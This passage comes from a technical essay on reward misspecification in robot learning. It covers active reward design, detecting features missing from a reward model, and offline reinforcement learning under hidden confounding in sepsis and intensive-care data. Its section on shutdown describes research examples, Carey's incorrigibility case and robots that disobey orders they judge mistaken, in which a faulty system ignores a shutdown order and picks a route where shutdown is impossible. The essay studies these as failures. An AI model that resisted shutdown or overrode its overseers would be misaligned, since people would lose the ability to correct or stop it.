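$$I = H\big[\text{answer}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\Big[H\big[\text{answer}\mid r^*\big]\Big].$$

$H$ is entropy, so a good question has an answer that the program cannot predict now but could predict given the true reward $r^*$.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on a flight-booking task and a navigation task, each with 20 features. After as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, results in new environments were better than with ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing questions by information gain improved results substantially and often recovered the true reward completely. But when the true reward included interactions between features and the program assumed that it did not, the posterior concentrated on a wrong candidate, as described earlier, and the program became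 confident but still performed badly in new environments.

Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. In the three-weight example, suppose the robot asks Alice to choose between a reward with lava at −20 and one with lava at 0. Both produce the same behaviour on the training map, so her answer gives the robot no information. On the map with the lava shortcut, the same question yields about 0.8 bits of information, and if she picks the detour, the robot becomes 89 per cent sure that lava is bad.

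The robot therefore has to choose environments as well as questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) generates environments in which the current proxy is likely to do badly and asks the designer about them. Robotics experts confirmed that these environments led to undesirable behaviour. The method draws from a given distribution of environments, so it can propose one with lava only if the distribution includes lava.

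*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) collects the environments that the agent meets in use into batches. The agent plans cautiously at first, and after each batch a designer answers questions about those environments. In 12 by 12 gridworlds, the earlier method came close to the best behaviour after about 50 answers but never identified the reward completely. The batch version identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the batch size, or about 40 answers when each batch introduced new features.

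These answers came from a simulated designer who knew the true reward, and people would probably make more mistakes. While still uncertain, the cautious agent also tended to stay near its starting point even when a rewarding path was safe enough, which Liampas calls "blindness to success".

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically what demonstrations in a given environment can reveal about the reward. For an environment $P$ and reward weights $\theta$, let $V_P^{\star}(\theta)$ be the value of the best policy. Its curvature in the direction of one weight measures how strongly that weight affects the expert's behaviour. On a map without lava, the curvature for the lava weight is zero, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal that weight. The paper's algorithm requests demonstrations where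 they should add the most new information, and it needed up to five times fewer than the methods it was compared with. The paper's guarantee extends to new environments, but if the available environments leave a relevant weight undetermined, some error remains however many demonstrations are collected.

Demonstrations can also leave it unclear whether a feature matters even when that feature is present. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright while carrying it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person was just busy with the cup. Merker and colleagues compare how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varies when a simulated robot does or does not optimize it. A language model supplies the prior over which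 features matter, and the robot then tells the person what it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the intended reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or passive data collection. But it chooses from a given list of features, and a feature that appears in none of the demonstrations, as lava might, doesn't vary across them. Variation would therefore provide no clue about lava, and the robot would ask about it only if the language model's prior gave it a reason to.

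## Robots whose reward model lacks a feature people care about

The Lavaland robot could be uncertain about lava only because some of its candidate rewards penalized lava. A robot cannot be uncertain in this way about a decisive feature that all its candidates lack, such as patients' sleep in the hospital robot's case. But people still act on the missing feature, so their orders, demonstrations and corrections may fit every candidate poorly, and a robot can check for this.

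### Orders that no weighting explains

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and chooses whether to follow it. The person knows the true reward weights and usually orders the best action. The robot infers the weights from the orders and takes the action that looks best under its estimate. The paper measures the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is how much more reward it earns on average than a robot that always obeys.

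Milli and colleagues proved that, when the reward model has the right features, a robot that acts on the mean of its posterior, and so sometimes disobeys, does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and better if the person makes mistakes.

Milli and colleagues then changed the robot's list of features in simulations where the person cared about ten features and chose among ten actions. The robot used the feature weights that made the person's past orders most likely. With extra features, it was more obedient than with the correct list and still reached the maximum advantage. With missing features, it was less obedient than it should have been and could earn less reward than a robot that simply obeyed. They conclude that designers should risk including too many features rather than too few.

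The hospital robot example shows why a missing feature makes a robot disobey. Suppose three corridors take 5, 10 and 15 minutes and use 5, 10 and 15 per cent of the battery. Whatever weights the robot gives to time and battery, the middle corridor never scores higher than both of the others. If the owner orders the robot to use it because nobody is sleeping there, the robot has to treat the order as a mistake, because its reward model has no feature for whether people are sleeping.

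Milli and colleagues use such orders to detect the problem. A robot that estimates the weights from a single order will follow that order whenever some weighting makes it the best action. With the right features, it should therefore agree with almost every first order. Their robot obeys the first $B$ orders regardless, and for each order $o_i$ it computes the most likely weights $\hat\theta_i$ from that order alone. It then calculates the share of orders it would have followed:

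$$\tilde{O}_1 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_a \hat\theta_i^{\top}\phi_i(a) = o_i\big\}.$$

If the share is clearly below 1, the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate. With ten trial orders, this robot earned more than the robot without the test when features were missing, and just as much when no features were missing.

The test is weak when the robot has many features relative to the number of actions it can choose from. With ten actions, a robot that knows only one of the ten features can explain only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature, so an order given for unrelated reasons would fail the test about 80 per cent of the time. A robot that knows nine features can explain every order, so it would pass the test despite missing a feature. This is because ten random points in nine dimensions are all corners of the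 shape they span, and each corner is the best point under some weighting of the features.

### A shutdown order that the robot ignores

The order a person most needs a robot to follow is the order to stop. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed how uncertainty about the reward can make a robot accept it. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide. If the human stops the action exactly when $U$ is negative, the robot gains

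$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

by waiting. This is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks $U$ could have either sign. If $U$ is 10 with a probability of 80 per cent and −10 otherwise, acting at once is worth 6 and waiting is worth 8. At 99 per cent, the values are 9.8 and 9.9. If the human also makes the wrong choice 2 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 9.7, and the robot does better by acting at once.

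The argument requires a candidate under which the action is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecified models to future work, and Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can go wrong. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot tries to maximize a reward that only the human knows.)

In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or start a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Once the system has started the risky action, the human can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the system computes the value of the risky action as $2+52\theta$.

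| Option | Value if θ = 0 | Value if θ = 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action, correct formula | 2 | −50 | −24 | 26 |
| Risky action, faulty formula | 2 | 54 | 28 | 26 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the human gives any orders, the faulty system is exactly as uncertain about the risky action as the correct one. But both values it considers possible for that action are above 1, so nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would make it stop. It treats the shutdown order as a human error and ignores it. In 5 per cent of cases, the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is about −1.05.

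If the programmers hard-code the system to obey shutdown orders, the human can earn 0.9 on average by first ordering the safe action, then ordering a shutdown if the system disobeys. In a variant with a route on which the human could not order a shutdown, the faulty system took that route.

Carey also describes a robot that would pass Milli and colleagues' test even though its model is broken. The human always orders the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats them as the same action, and the robot always carries out the worse one. It predicts the orders perfectly, so after the trial period it acts on its own and still takes the worse one. Carey therefore argues for a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the reward model, the prior or the list of actions is wrong.

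### Measuring whether any candidate fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a graded measure of misfit into the inference itself. Their robot learns costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The probability that a person demonstrates path $x$ is

$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x)}}{\sum_{\bar{x}} e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(\bar{x})}},$$

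where $\Phi(x)$ contains the path's feature totals, $\theta$ contains their weights, and the sum covers the available paths. In Lavaland, $\beta$ was a fixed number for the designer's skill. Here the robot estimates it together with $\theta$ and uses it as its confidence that the person's input makes sense under $\theta$. At $\beta=0$, the person might as well be choosing at random. The weights always have length 1, because doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would otherwise give the same probabilities.

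In an invented example, a robot arm carrying coffee considers two explanations of what a person wants: keeping the cup close to the table, or keeping it away from the laptop. Path 1 stays low but crosses the laptop, so its penalty is 0 under the table explanation and 2 under the laptop explanation. The corresponding penalties are 2 and 0 for path 2, and 2 and 1 for path 3. The person demonstrates path 3 because it keeps the coffee away from their body, a feature missing from the robot's reward model. One version of the robot assumes that $\beta$ is 3, while the other initially treats 0 and 3 as equally likely.

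| Robot's belief | Fixed β | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop explanation, after one demonstration | 95% | 53% |
| Laptop explanation, after five demonstrations | Over 99.99% | 50% |
| β is 0, after one demonstration | – | 93% |
| β is 0, after five demonstrations | – | Over 99.99% |

Both explanations are poor, but the laptop explanation is better, so the robot with the fixed $\beta$ becomes certain of it, just as the posterior in the corridor example settled on the better of two wrong candidates. The spread of a posterior over $\theta$ depends on how the candidates compare with each other, so it can vanish even when all of them are wrong. The estimate of $\beta$, by contrast, depends on how well the candidates predict what the person does.

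Estimating $\beta$ also keeps the posterior over $\theta$ spread out, so the second robot remains uncertain about the value of each path. But that uncertainty is only about the table and the laptop, so a planner that avoided uncertain paths would have no reason to keep the coffee away from the person.

### Tests with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 weightings of three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop) and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100.

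When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations individually gave the correct weights with high confidence. Combining all 12 also gave the correct weights, but the most likely $\beta$ was about 1 instead of 100, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, the most likely $\beta$ was low for every weighting, because the robot had no feature for the cup's distance from a person's body.

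The measure was less reliable when a known feature was correlated with the missing one. In another test, the arm's start and end points stayed the same but the person was in a different position, and some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. When people demonstrated these paths, the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Other people demonstrated a short path without regard to the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low confidence. With all 12 combined, confidence was lower than when people really had been avoiding the laptop, so varied demonstrations partly exposed the error.

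The researchers also developed a faster version for physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. It compares the actual push $u$ with $u^*$, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the model's weight on a person's effort. In a simplified case where the robot's reward model includes only height, a push of 3 units straight down has no wasted effort, so confidence is as high as possible. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has a total strength of 5, so the difference in the denominator is $25-9=16$ and confidence is much lower.

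From $\hat\beta$ and the resulting path, the robot estimates the probability $p$ that its features explain the push, and updates its weights by

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi(x_D)-\Phi(x_R)\big).$$

The planned path is $x_R$, the path implied by the push is $x_D$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. At $p=1$ the update is ordinary learning from corrections, and at $p=0$ the robot learns nothing from the push. To calibrate $p$, Bobu and colleagues told 12 more people which feature to correct and recorded their pushes. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature ($p$-value 0.0017).

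Another 12 people took part in the main user study. The robot arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and its reward model included the relevant feature in half of the tasks. Each person corrected the arm under both learning methods. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired feature values than the robot that always learned fully from corrections (*p* = 0.001), and its weights changed less along the way (*p* = 0.0025). When the feature was included, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure.

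Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. The method can prevent wrong updates without being able to add the missing feature to the robot's reward model.

### What low confidence leaves open

Low confidence may also mean that the robot has the right features but a wrong model of human behaviour. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this from a missing feature. In a likely example from their own tests, the robot had a feature for distance from the table, and by its definition the best path dropped to the table immediately and then stayed low. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy. A single demonstration was often not enough to identify the goal, though all 12 together were. An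 engineer who took low confidence after one demonstration as proof of a missing feature would have searched for one unnecessarily.

The opposite mistake, failing to detect a missing feature, is more likely with a large or flexible set of candidates, because some candidate may explain almost any single input. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem and expect that detecting misspecification in such sets will take many varied inputs. This weakens Milli and colleagues' advice to add features, because a longer list makes a missing feature less likely but also harder to detect.

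When the fit is bad, Milli and colleagues' robot defers to the person, whereas Bobu and colleagues' arm yields to the push but learns little from it and continues with an objective that still lacks the feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could instead stop and ask for clarification if the most likely $\beta$ falls below a threshold for every candidate. Stopping to ask seems the safer use of the signal, since a person who keeps pushing may be trying to prevent harm.

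### Teaching the robot the missing feature

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which presented the first version of the method, said that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature as well as detect it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the robot ask a person to teach it the missing feature. The person guides the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to somewhere farther away. A neural network then learns a feature that decreases along these movements. In experiments, this took less data and generalized better than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations.

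*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) connects this to corrections. The robot first checks whether its features explain a correction. If they don't, the person teaches it a new feature, and the robot then learns from the original correction.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to robots that guess a user's goal and help the user reach it. If no known goal explains the user's input, the robot returns control, watches the user finish the task and adds the new goal to its list. In a user study, this method outperformed earlier ones when the user's goal was not on the list, and still performed well when it was.

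A robot may still attribute a correction to the wrong feature, because one push can change several features. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by having the person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the difference.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address the easier case in which the robot's reward model includes the feature but people demonstrated it poorly. A posterior based on those demonstrations can concentrate on the wrong weight for that feature. Their robot therefore resets its belief about that weight to a flat prior, while keeping what it inferred about the well-demonstrated features. It then asks people to choose between two movements at a time. Because it is again uncertain about the neglected feature, it picks pairs that differ in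 that feature.

In simulation, this robot scored 13.0 per cent higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. In a study with 12 people, the new prior and telling people which feature to concentrate on each improved the learned reward significantly. But the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis in that study. In practice, the robot has to work out from the demonstrations which features people neglected, and any errors carry over into the prior.

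### Asking about outcomes

A person may also leave something out of a reward because they are wrong about what the robot will do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of a supervisor who wants an agent to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed up the switches. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor sends the agent to the unsafe state, so there is no single "true" reward for the agent to infer.

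They therefore define misspecification by what the user expects to happen. An expectation limits how often the agent visits certain states, with a limit of zero for a forbidden state. A reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the real environment violates an expectation.

Their algorithm starts from the written reward and the user's beliefs about the environment. It works out which states every optimal policy would visit if those beliefs were true, and treats those states as possible goals. It treats states that no optimal policy would visit as possibly forbidden. It then looks for a policy in the real environment that reaches all the possible goals and avoids everything possibly forbidden. If no such policy exists, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict.

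If the hospital robot's owner believes the door to a ward is locked, they may see no need to penalize the robot for waking patients. No route they can imagine goes through the ward, so the algorithm treats the ward as possibly forbidden. If the door is actually open and every other route is blocked, the robot asks before going in. It can do this without a feature for sleep or any spread in its value estimates.

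Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of gridworld with up to 144 cells. It needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task, and took less than four minutes. Its policies violated no expectations, whereas those from a simplified form of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 on average. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the simplified method did not calculate a posterior and could not ask questions.

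The algorithm also knew the simulated user's beliefs about the environment and always received correct answers to its questions, advantages that a real robot might lack. A robot can ask only about states it can tell apart. If its description of the ward is the same whether or not anyone is asleep there, the owner can only allow the ward at all times or forbid it altogether.

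## Hidden patient conditions in treatment data

The hospital robot could also learn from the log of a human porter who used to carry the supplies. Suppose the porter looked into the ward before each trip, then took corridor A if there was nobody to wake and corridor B otherwise. The log records the reward correctly but doesn't record whether patients were there. No trip through A woke anyone, so A averages 8 in the log and B averages 5. A robot that learns from this log and cannot see patients will always take A, wake people on half of its trips and earn −2 on average. With 10,000 trips through A in the log, the standard error of A's logged average is only 0.02.

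When the robot gathered its own data without seeing patients, A's average was correct, and the disturbed patients produced a large aleatoric variance. The porter's log shows neither the correct average nor the large variance, because the porter chose the corridor based on the same factor that determined the reward. This is hidden confounding, in which a factor missing from the data influences both the action and the result.

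Unmeasured confounding is a particular danger in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible, and that unrecorded factors create spurious associations between actions and rewards. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a simulated hopping robot. The offline data included all 11 measurements of the robot's state, but the agent using the data could not observe the angle of the thigh joint. Even the best standard methods performed worse without that angle.

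### Two explanations of the same records

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three actions, which can stand for treatments A, B and C. The dataset contains only the treatment and the result. A and C each succeeded in 60 per cent of cases, and B in 50 per cent.

In World 1, no condition is hidden and doctors chose among the treatments at random, so the observed success rates are the true ones. In World 2, half of the patients have a condition that doctors can recognize but do not record. The numbers below are invented, but they reproduce the averages in Pace and colleagues' example.

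| World 2 | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients without the condition who get it | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Share of patients with the condition who get it | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Success without the condition | 79% | 50% | 3% |
| Success with the condition | 3% | 50% | 79% |
| Success in the records | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Success if every patient got it | 41% | 50% | 41% |

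Three quarters of the patients who got A did not have the condition, so A's recorded success rate is $0.75 \times 79 + 0.25 \times 3 = 60$ per cent. Only half of all patients are without the condition, so the rate would fall to 41 per cent if everyone got A. An agent that cannot see the condition should therefore choose B in World 2 and A or C in World 1. Each combination of treatment and result is as common in World 1 as in World 2, so no number of records can show which world is real.

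### Delphic uncertainty

Pace and colleagues call a model a compatible world if it reproduces the probability of every possible record. It has to specify what the hidden factor is, how common its values are, how it affected the doctors' choices, and how it affects rewards and the patient's next state. Delphic uncertainty is the variance of a policy's value across compatible worlds. The law of total variance, which split uncertainty into two parts earlier, now gives three:

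$$\mathrm{Var}(Q^{\pi}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w,\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Q^{\pi}\mid\theta,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}(\mathbb{E}[Q^{\pi}\mid\theta,w])\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{w}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q^{\pi}\mid w]\big)}_{\text{delphic}}.$$

Here $w$ is a compatible world and $\theta$ contains the parameters of the value function in that world. Suppose Worlds 1 and 2 are equally likely and the records are unlimited, so the epistemic part is zero. Treatment A has a value of 0.6 in one world and 0.41 in the other. Its aleatoric part is the average of $0.6\times0.4$ and $0.41\times0.59$, or about 0.241, and its delphic part is $0.095^2$, or about 0.009. The delphic part for treatment B is zero.

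More data cannot reduce the delphic part, because compatible worlds assign the same probability to every record and the odds between them never change. Similarly, data from ordinary CoinRun levels cannot distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the right end. The size of the delphic part therefore depends on how much weight the designers give each world at the start, and more data will not correct badly chosen weights.

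### Training several worlds

The algorithm, Delphic ORL (for "offline reinforcement learning"), trains an ensemble of models, each with a latent variable $z$, an unobserved quantity that helps explain the data. One part of each model estimates $z$ from a patient's whole record. Two other parts predict the doctors' actions and the total reward from the patient's state and $z$. Training favors accurate predictions and penalizes estimates of $z$ that are far from a prior. The researchers made the models differ by giving $z$ between 1 and 16 dimensions and varying the width of the prior.

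Each world then estimates the value of a new policy $\pi$, with $\pi_{b}$ standing for the doctors' policy:

$$Q_w^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{b,w}(a\mid s,z)}\;Q_w^{\pi_b}(s,a,z)\right].$$

The fraction gives more weight to patients who got a treatment they were unlikely to get. In World 2, patients with the condition were a third as likely to get A as patients without it, so each patient with the condition who got A counts three times as much. This changes the recorded 60 per cent to 41 per cent. The correction covers only one step, and later steps still follow the doctors' policy.

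The variance of these estimates across worlds is the delphic uncertainty $u_d$. Delphic ORL subtracts it from the learning target of an existing offline method:

$$Q'_{\text{target}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) - \lambda\,u_d^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The existing method was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which already lowers the values of actions that the data hardly cover. The weight $\lambda$ controls the extra caution. If Worlds 1 and 2 were the whole ensemble, the average value would be 0.505 for A and 0.5 for B. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.55 would then make the agent choose B.

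Pace and colleagues ran the three-action example with 5,000 records from World 2. Ordinary estimates were 0.59 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.59 for C, each with an epistemic uncertainty of 0.02, so an agent that penalized only epistemic uncertainty would have chosen A or C. The ensemble of worlds gave $0.46 \pm 0.29$, $0.53 \pm 0.02$ and $0.59 \pm 0.28$ for A, B and C. Its estimate for C was still far too high, and the agent avoided C only because its uncertainty was penalized.

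### Simulated sepsis patients

The first larger test used a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agent receives each patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and blood sugar, and chooses at each step whether to give antibiotics, ventilation or vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Its reward is 1 if the patient recovers and −1 if the patient dies. One patient in five has diabetes. The simulated doctor that produced the data had access to each patient's diabetes status, but the dataset did not include it.

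Pace and colleagues measured the strength of the confounding by $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which the hidden condition changes the probability of any treatment. $\Gamma$ is 1 when the doctor ignores the condition, and it is 3 in the World 2 table. In the simulator, more patients reduced epistemic uncertainty but not delphic uncertainty. Delphic uncertainty rose more with $\Gamma$ than the other kinds did, and it was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose simulated effect depended on diabetes. The spread therefore identified the affected treatment even though the models had no information about diabetes.

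The agent still had to use that information well. The researchers compared several ways to use it at $\Gamma = 46$, measuring returns on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| Learning by acting in the simulator | 67.8 |
| CQL with the delphic penalty | 54.9 |
| Imitating the simulated doctor | 38.5 |
| CQL with the penalty, using only worlds that respect Γ = 46 | 32.7 |
| CQL | 31.1 |
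| CQL without actions above an uncertainty threshold | 24.6 |
| CQL with the lowest value from any world | 18.1 |

Planning for the worst case kept the Lavaland robot out of the lava, but here it did worse than ignoring the problem. In the fourth row, the researchers kept only the worlds that respected the simulator's real limit on $\Gamma$, which were two of the ten, and performance collapsed. Most members of the successful ensemble were therefore wrong about how strongly the doctor had relied on the hidden condition, but their disagreement was still useful.

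### Intensive-care records

The second test used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays at Bern University Hospital, with over 200 measured variables. The agent decided each hour whether to give fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. It received a reward of -1 for each hour in which the patient's circulation was failing, 2 for the hour after a recovery, and 1 for all other hours.

Nobody knows what the doctors in Bern saw but did not record, so Pace and colleagues created hidden factors by removing up to 14 variables, including age, weight and several diagnoses, from the training data. They put the variables back to estimate how well each learned policy would have done.

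| Variables removed | Γ | Imitation | CQL | Delphic ORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

Removing all 14 variables lowered CQL's score by 8.9 points, and the delphic penalty recovered 2.9 of them. When no variables were removed, the penalty's extra caution did not significantly change the score. Delphic uncertainty rose more when the researchers removed age or the neurological diagnosis than when they removed the orthopaedic diagnosis, which had influenced the doctors' choices much less.

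These scores are estimates from old records, since no patient received the learned treatments. They correct for the 14 variables but not for factors the hospital never recorded, which are the reason the method is needed.

As a separate check, six clinicians looked at 45 synthetic patient histories and chose between two treatments, without knowing that one came from the imitation policy and the other from Delphic ORL or CQL. With all 14 variables removed, they preferred Delphic ORL to imitation about 58 per cent of the time, and CQL to imitation about 41 per cent of the time. This is weak support, because the clinicians agreed with one another in only 66 per cent of choices. One of them commented that a doctor who lacked information about a patient would probably treat more conservatively. Delphic ORL's treatments were similarly conservative. For many severely ill patients, they included less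 fluid and fewer vasopressors than the real doctors gave.

### What the spread depends on

An ordinary ensemble would have missed the hidden condition, because without a latent variable every member learns that treatment A succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The designers have to suspect a hidden factor and include a latent variable for it in the models, much as ACE had to construct two reward functions for CoinRun.

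They also have to decide which of the worlds compatible with the records to include, and there are far more than two. A third of the patients got A and 60 per cent of them recovered, so a fifth of all patients got A and recovered. The records don't show how the other two thirds would have done on A, so its success rate across all patients could be anywhere from 20 to 87 per cent. The same reasoning puts B between 17 and 83 per cent. The ranges are equally wide, so the full set of compatible worlds gives no reason to regard B as safer. B's uncertainty of only 0.02 in the experiment must have come from the particular models the researchers trained. They acknowledge that the best way to approximate the full set is an open question.

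Sensitivity analysis, an older approach, makes this choice explicit. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, a practitioner sets a limit on how much hidden factors can affect the relation between treatment and outcome, then calculates the range of values possible within that limit. The limit has to come from medical knowledge. The estimate is trustworthy if the range is narrow, and more data are needed if it is wide. If $\Gamma$ is at most 3 in the example, A's success rate lies between 33 and 82 per cent and B's between 25 and 75. A planner that compared the lower ends would pick A, the wrong choice in World 2.

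Delphic uncertainty also can't establish that a hidden factor exists. Pace and colleagues expect the trained worlds to agree when there is no confounding, but their own example shows that they can still disagree. Worlds 1 and 2 produce the same records, so the algorithm would compute the same uncertainty and choose B in both. In World 1, that would unnecessarily give up 10 percentage points of success. The sepsis data were more informative because each patient's diabetes persisted through a series of treatments and responses, which gave the models evidence about it.

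The factor must also have affected both the doctors' choices and the recorded results. If it affected only the results, there is no bias to detect.

### When the reward leaves out the factor

Suppose treatment A leaves many survivors in lasting pain, but the recorded reward counts only recovery. The Q-values in every compatible world predict the recorded reward, so even if a world includes a latent variable for pain, changing that variable would not change any Q-value. If nothing confounds recovery itself, all the worlds will value A at its recovery rate, and delphic uncertainty will be zero however much pain A causes.

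This problem may appear in the clinicians' ratings. When the researchers had removed no variables, the clinicians preferred the imitation policy to both Delphic ORL and CQL, even though those two scored higher on the recorded reward. Pace and colleagues explain that the reward is "necessarily distinct from doctors' internal objective". Comparing the policies with doctors' judgement revealed this difference. The delphic penalty did not correct it, and its definition gives no reason to expect that it would.

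### Finding blind spots with outside help

An older method, described in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), uses feedback from an "oracle", a person or better-equipped system that sees the full situation, including the factor the agent misses. The paper gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car will confidently keep driving when it should pull over. The paper notes that an agent with such a flawed view of the world cannot learn calibrated uncertainty estimates.

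They define a blind spot as a state, as the agent perceives it, in which its action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same. One complaint from the oracle therefore proves a blind spot, but even many approvals can't rule one out, because the situation that makes the action unacceptable, such as an ambulance approaching, may not have come up yet. The method estimates how noisy the feedback is, combines the labels for each state, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states the oracle has not judged. The agent then asks for help wherever the classifier predicts one.

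In a version of the game FlappyBird, the agent had learned to fly high, which was dangerous near copper pipes, and it could not tell copper pipes from steel ones. With an oracle that objected only to costly mistakes, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. After learning from corrections of its own flights, the agent scored −125 while asking 14 per cent of the time. Learning from the oracle's demonstrations worked less well because the oracle always flew low near copper, so the demonstrations never covered the dangerous states. When the oracle also confirmed that the agent's differing actions in the safe states were acceptable, the agent rarely asked for help and scored −373, lower than the agent that never asked.

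This approach can reveal a factor that the training reward ignores, because the oracle judges actions by the real task. In the researchers' other game, the training reward always favoured moving towards falling fruit, and the oracle objected when the fruit was bad. But the blind spots must correlate with something the agent can observe, such as the size or colour of an ambulance. If the classifier couldn't distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones, the agent would have to ask for help in both or in neither.

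*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that infers which features an agent or a person cannot see, and distinguishes the resulting errors from carelessness. Given 100 actions by a colour-blind agent in a gridworld, the model assigned a 70 per cent probability to the correct answer, that the agent could see an object's position but not its colour. The method requires the observer to know the full set of features and the best policy, which would make it hard to use on intensive-care records.

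### Measuring how much is missing

The doctors' choices are some evidence of what they knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors choose one treatment when blood pressure is low, as it is for a quarter of patients, and another when it is high. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning rates the second treatment as better and counts the doctors as mistaken a quarter of the time. An equally good explanation is that the doctors were right and the dataset is incomplete.

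Benac and colleagues assume the second explanation and calculate the smallest amount of missing information that would make the doctors' actions look optimal:

$$\min_{z,\theta}\ \sum_n \lVert z_n\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n,t}\big\lVert a_{nt}-\pi^{*}_{r_\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\big\rVert \le \zeta.$$

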